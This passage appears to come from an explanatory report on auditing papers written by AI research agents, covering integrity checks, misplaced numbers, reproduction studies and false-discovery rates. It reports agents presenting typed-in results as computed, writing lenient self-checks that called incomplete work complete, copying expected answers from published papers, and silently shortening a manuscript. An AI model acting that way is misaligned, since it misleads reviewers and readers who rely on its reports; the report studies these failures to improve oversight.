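| The paper misreports the results of the older method | 15 |
| The agent typed in results and presented them as computed | 2 |

GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents passed on none. A paper failed the check if it failed any single item. If passing 90% of the items had been enough, the top three agents would have passed on 31 of their 45 papers, and the other six agents still on none.

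Agents' checks of their own work often repeated the original mistake. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its program launched them at only one. The agent then wrote a completion check that used the program's list of runs instead of the plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned runs had never started. Lee and colleagues read 64 of the agents' work records and found overly lenient self-checks in 58.

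The judge that graded the papers was GPT-6 Astra, the same model as the highest-scoring agent. It was fairly consistent, giving 86.5% of a sample of 52 papers the same overall grade in all four runs. The scientists also criticised some of the papers, and the judge agreed with all 41 of their criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal and with 83% of the major weaknesses that its list of conditions covered. But a judge that always found fault would also have agreed with every criticism, and none of the scientists' questions were about whether a paper matched its logs.

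In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. It passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge had passed six. The number of failures therefore depends on the judge, but even the more lenient one failed 18 of the 30.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers in the papers came from the wrong source in the agent's files, though people often describe such failures as fabrication. They traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand, of which 211 were results rather than settings or other numbers. They matched 158 of the results to the right source. Another 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and six were not in the files. The four-in-five estimate adjusts for the sample not being a simple random one.

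One paper reported that a method increased the number of CNOT gates, a basic quantum operation, by a factor of 1.57, but the 1.57 in the agent's files was the time in seconds that one step had taken. Another paper reported the older method's score of 0.9992 as the new method's. Some papers presented the result of a single run as an average of several.

A reviewer who searches the files for a reported number will therefore miss most of these errors. In the two samples, such a search accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the results files. When the program certified a number, it was right in 78 of 85 cases. But it certified only about a quarter of all results, and people could trace 80 of the 126 it left uncertified. A person needs to check the numbers it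 does not certify, but the lack of certification is not evidence that they are wrong.

A language model given the same evidence recognised nearly all the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted seven. When both accepted a number that had not been used to tune the methods, they were right in 51 of 52 cases.

These are all failures of reporting, but an accurately reported study can still rest on an artifact. The chest X-ray network's score of 0.931 was correct and came from the right run, so checking the paper against its logs would have found no error, even though much of the score reflected which hospital had taken the X-ray. A real effect may also be misreported, for example in a paper that reports ten runs when there were nine. Reviewers need accurate reports to detect artifacts because they must know what an agent did before they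 can work out what might have gone wrong.

### What should reviewers receive?

Each kind of record helps a reviewer to answer a different question:

| Record | What a reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|
| Provenance of the data, including who selected, scanned and labelled them, when, and with which software | Whether any of these steps differed between the groups or periods in the comparison |
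| Code, with the exact version of the data | Whether the analysis matches its description and gives the reported numbers |
| Logs of every run | Whether the agent did the work, changed datasets or used test scores to pick a winner |
| Discarded analyses | How many attempts the result took and whether it depends on one choice |
| A sample of the passages, images or records behind the main result | Whether the labels and scores mean what the paper says |

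Code and logs help reviewers find faults in how a finding is reported. Access to them raised an AI auditor's accuracy from about chance to 74%. The data's provenance and the original records are more useful for finding artifacts. Researchers noticed the reversed X-rays at Mount Sinai only by looking at the images. The sample of records that reviewers see should be random and should include cases that fit the finding badly, because an agent that chooses its own examples may choose only convincing ones.

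Asking for these records does not guarantee that reviewers will get them. In *Into the Unknown*, 128 of the 135 papers came with missing or inadequate files, although the instructions had listed what to provide. Complete logs can also be too long to read; one agent recorded a median of 4,409 steps per paper. Reviewers need an index that links each reported number to the run and file that produced it. The simplest way to create one is to have a program copy the numbers from the results files into the paper.

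*Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) used such a process to study decision-making programs in a game and a simulated conveyor system. AI agents helped design the experiments, wrote the code and drafted the analyses. Before each experiment, the researchers registered the plan and computed its hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. They tested every analysis script on positive and negative controls before applying it to the results. A script then produced each reported number from the logs, and a program checked the reported numbers against the logs. The checks caught two errors, one of which was that an agent had shortened the manuscript without saying so.

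Historical data need a longer account, because much of their provenance predates the computer files. Katherine Bode, who criticised large-scale text analysis for neglecting book history, proposes that scholars publish a dataset as a scholarly edition, the form in which editors of a Shakespeare play explain which early printings survive, how they differ and why they chose one reading over another. In *A World of Fiction*, Bode does this for a collection of stories from digitised nineteenth-century Australian newspapers. The edition combines a curated dataset with a critical apparatus, which records how the stories passed from print to library to database, along with the editor's decisions and doubts. Bode found many of the stories by searching for words that typically head an instalment, such as "chapter". A reader who knows this can ask whether the search missed short tales without chapters,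 and whether a trend in story length could be an artifact of the search.

An edition of this kind takes expert work, but many later studies can use it. It can't supply details that nobody documented, such as the word lists that the Dutch newspaper archive failed to record. It also describes only one state of a collection, so researchers have to name the version they used.

### Can people and agents reproduce results and find errors?

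Reviewers miss some errors even when they have all the files. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social science paper, look for coding errors and propose further checks. Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT freely. In the AI-led teams, people passed the files to ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the paper, data or code themselves.

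| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors as AI-assisted teams, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. A major error was one that could in theory affect the paper's claims, such as a wrongly defined variable. The experiment did not establish why the AI-assisted teams found fewer. They may have trusted ChatGPT's reading of the code, or spent time on prompts instead of on the data.

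The organisers had already reproduced all the results, and they included papers with coding errors they knew about. Those errors did not stop the code from producing the published numbers, so a successful reproduction is weak evidence that the code is right.

The experiment took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and newer agents are much better at running other people's code. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on 54 papers. Claude Code reproduced every selected result for 78% of the papers, and Codex did so for 36%. People had already reproduced the results in almost all the tasks, so the scores measure the agents' skill, not how reproducible social science is. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) attributes the agents' remaining errors in a similar exercise mainly to unreleased details of the original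 study and inconsistencies in its published values.

Alizadeh and colleagues also included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code were missing. Both agents always recognised this when they did not have the published paper. When they had it, Claude Code recognised it 63% of the time and Codex 90%, because they tended to copy the expected number from the text. An agent that checks a result should therefore get the data, code and question first, and see the published answer only after it has given its own. This benchmark does not test whether agents have become better at finding the major errors that people found in 2024.

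### How volume changes the odds

The share of false findings depends on how many hypotheses agents test as well as on how carefully they test each one. Suppose agents test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. With 80% power, they detect 80 of the true ones. With a 5% error rate, they also get positive results for 45 of the 900 false ones. The share of positive results that are false is:

false share = false positives / (false positives + true positives) = 45 / (45 + 80) = 36%

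Now suppose artifacts make another 90 false hypotheses look true, a tenth of the 900 false ones. The false share rises to 135 / (135 + 80) = 63%. A stricter significance threshold removes most of the chance findings but leaves the artifacts:

| Error rate | Artifacts | True positives | False positives from chance | False positives from artifacts | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 80 | 45 | 0 | 36% |
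| 5% | 90 | 80 | 45 | 90 | 63% |
| 0.5% | None | 80 | 4.5 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 90 | 80 | 4.5 | 90 | 54% |

The last two rows assume the agents have enough extra data to keep the same statistical power. More data would not remove the artifacts and might make more of them statistically significant.

Ioannidis (2005) popularized this kind of calculation in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, which included bias as well as chance. Ioannidis argued that in many fields, published findings may be "simply accurate measures of the prevailing bias". The figures above are invented, and the result depends heavily on the starting share of true hypotheses. If half of the 1,000 were true and artifacts still affected a tenth of the false ones, the false share would be only about 16%. An agent that searches every pair of variables in a dataset is likely to start with a much lower share of true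 hypotheses than a scientist who tests one well-supported idea.

Checking also becomes expensive. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 per study for reproductions at ten leading economics journals. At that price, reproducing the 215 positive results in the second row would cost about $78,000, or $7.8 million if agents tested 100,000 hypotheses instead of 1,000. These reproductions would rerun the code, which would leave nearly all the artifacts in place.

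### A surge of papers from one health survey

*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) describes what may be an early example of this problem. Suchak and colleagues searched for papers that linked a single factor to a single health condition using NHANES, the American health survey from the earlier example of vitamin D and depression. They found an average of four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to October 9. They suspect that AI tools and paper mills, businesses that sell low-quality or invented papers, contributed to the rise, but they did not determine which papers had used AI.

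Depression was the most common condition, with 28 papers that each reported a statistically significant link to a different factor or a variant of one. Each paper treated its test as if it were the only one. Suchak and colleagues treated them as a single set and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries. It ranks the P values from smallest to largest and adjusts each one:

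adjusted P = P × m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m) / rank

After correction for the number of tests, only 13 of the 28 links remained significant, and the P value for vitamin D rose from 0.032 to 0.153. The correction deals only with chance, so a link that survives it may still come from a confound. The correction can also exclude real links.

The correction was also probably too mild, because it counted only the 28 published links, and nobody knows how many tests the researchers ran. The link between depression and inflammatory bowel disease had a P value of 0.002, the 13th smallest of the 28, and remained significant after correction, with an adjusted value of 0.017. If the 28 links were the only ones published from 700 tests, about the number of variables in a recent round of the survey, the adjusted value would be 0.77.

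Researchers also chose which years to analyse. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, only four used all the available years. Two of the others linked the measure to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had suitable data from 1999 to 2020. A reviewer who sees one of these papers cannot tell whether the researchers had a good reason for their choice or had tried several periods. Byrne and Stender (2025) note in *More science friction for less science fiction* that similar manuscripts have reportedly overwhelmed some journals.

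### A public register of hypotheses

Reviewers could correct for unpublished tests if they knew how many there had been. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a central public register where AI research agents would have to enter each hypothesis, in machine-readable form, before running a simulation or an automated laboratory test. Clinical trials must already be registered, but researchers in many other fields avoid registration because of the extra work. An agent could do it automatically. The register would also preserve failed hypotheses, which journals seldom publish, and developers could use them to train later agents.

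Registration would expose an agent that tried 700 links and reported one. It is less effective for existing datasets, because an agent can explore the data first and register the pattern afterwards, or its language model may have learned the pattern from earlier papers. To prevent this, the organisation that holds the data would have to release them only after registration or keep part of them back. Registration would not expose an artifact, since a hypothesis registered in advance can appear to hold only because of how someone scanned the records. Bisht and colleagues acknowledge that getting everyone to comply would be hard.

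Many of the entries might also be near-copies of each other. When Bisht and colleagues asked language models to extend papers on materials science, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas by their measure, and ten from ten different models amounted to only 3.6. If several agents register the same idea and confirm it on the same dataset, reviewers should count that as roughly one result.

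### Where should limited attention go?

A random audit is the best way to estimate how common false findings are. Its precision depends mainly on the number of findings checked, not on the total. If reviewers thoroughly checked 50 random findings and 63% were false, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, whether the full set contained 1,000 findings or a million. Random selection also keeps an agent's developer from knowing which findings will go unchecked. But an audit of 50 of the 215 findings in the example would expose only about 31 of the 135 false ones.

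To prevent harm, reviewers should concentrate on claims that someone will act on and that a check could overturn. A link between a drug and a side effect deserves more attention than a curiosity about word frequencies, and the most useful check tests whether the link comes from its most likely artifact. But everything else may then go unexamined. In *Into the Unknown*, the judge examined only a few headline numbers per paper. It rated Claude Opus 5.5 highly, but the tracing program could certify only 14% of that agent's numbers, compared with 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the agent reported its headline numbers correctly and was less careful with the rest, though they have not confirmed this. To guard against this pattern, reviewers could also check a few numbers chosen at random.

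AI screening can cover every paper, but its value depends on how common false findings are. Suppose a checker flags 80% of false findings and 30% of true ones, roughly the rates of the AI auditor described earlier. Among the 215 findings, it would flag 108 false and 24 true ones, so most of its flags would be correct. It would leave 83 findings unflagged, about 27 of them false. If only one finding in ten were false, most of its flags would be wrong. In either case, an editor who rejected everything it flagged would lose 30% of the true findings. Flags are therefore more useful for deciding what people should read first than for deciding what to reject.

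Adding more AI checkers helps less than it would if they made independent errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a panel of nine model judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. It also reports that agents reviewing student projects reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context, which include many artifacts. People should therefore check a random sample of the papers that pass AI screening to learn what the screening misses.

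Mathematics needs far less of this work when a computer checks the proof. A proof assistant is a program that verifies each logical step and identifies any step that fails, often within seconds. Once it accepts a proof, reviewers know that the theorem as written is true without reading thousands of lines. They still have to check that the theorem is the intended one. A definition may differ slightly from the usual one, or a theorem about every object with two properties may be trivially true because no object can have both. This problem resembles construct validity but is much smaller, because the definitions and the statement are all on the page. Reviewers of an empirical study also have to ask how the data were produced, which no program can determine from the finished file alone.
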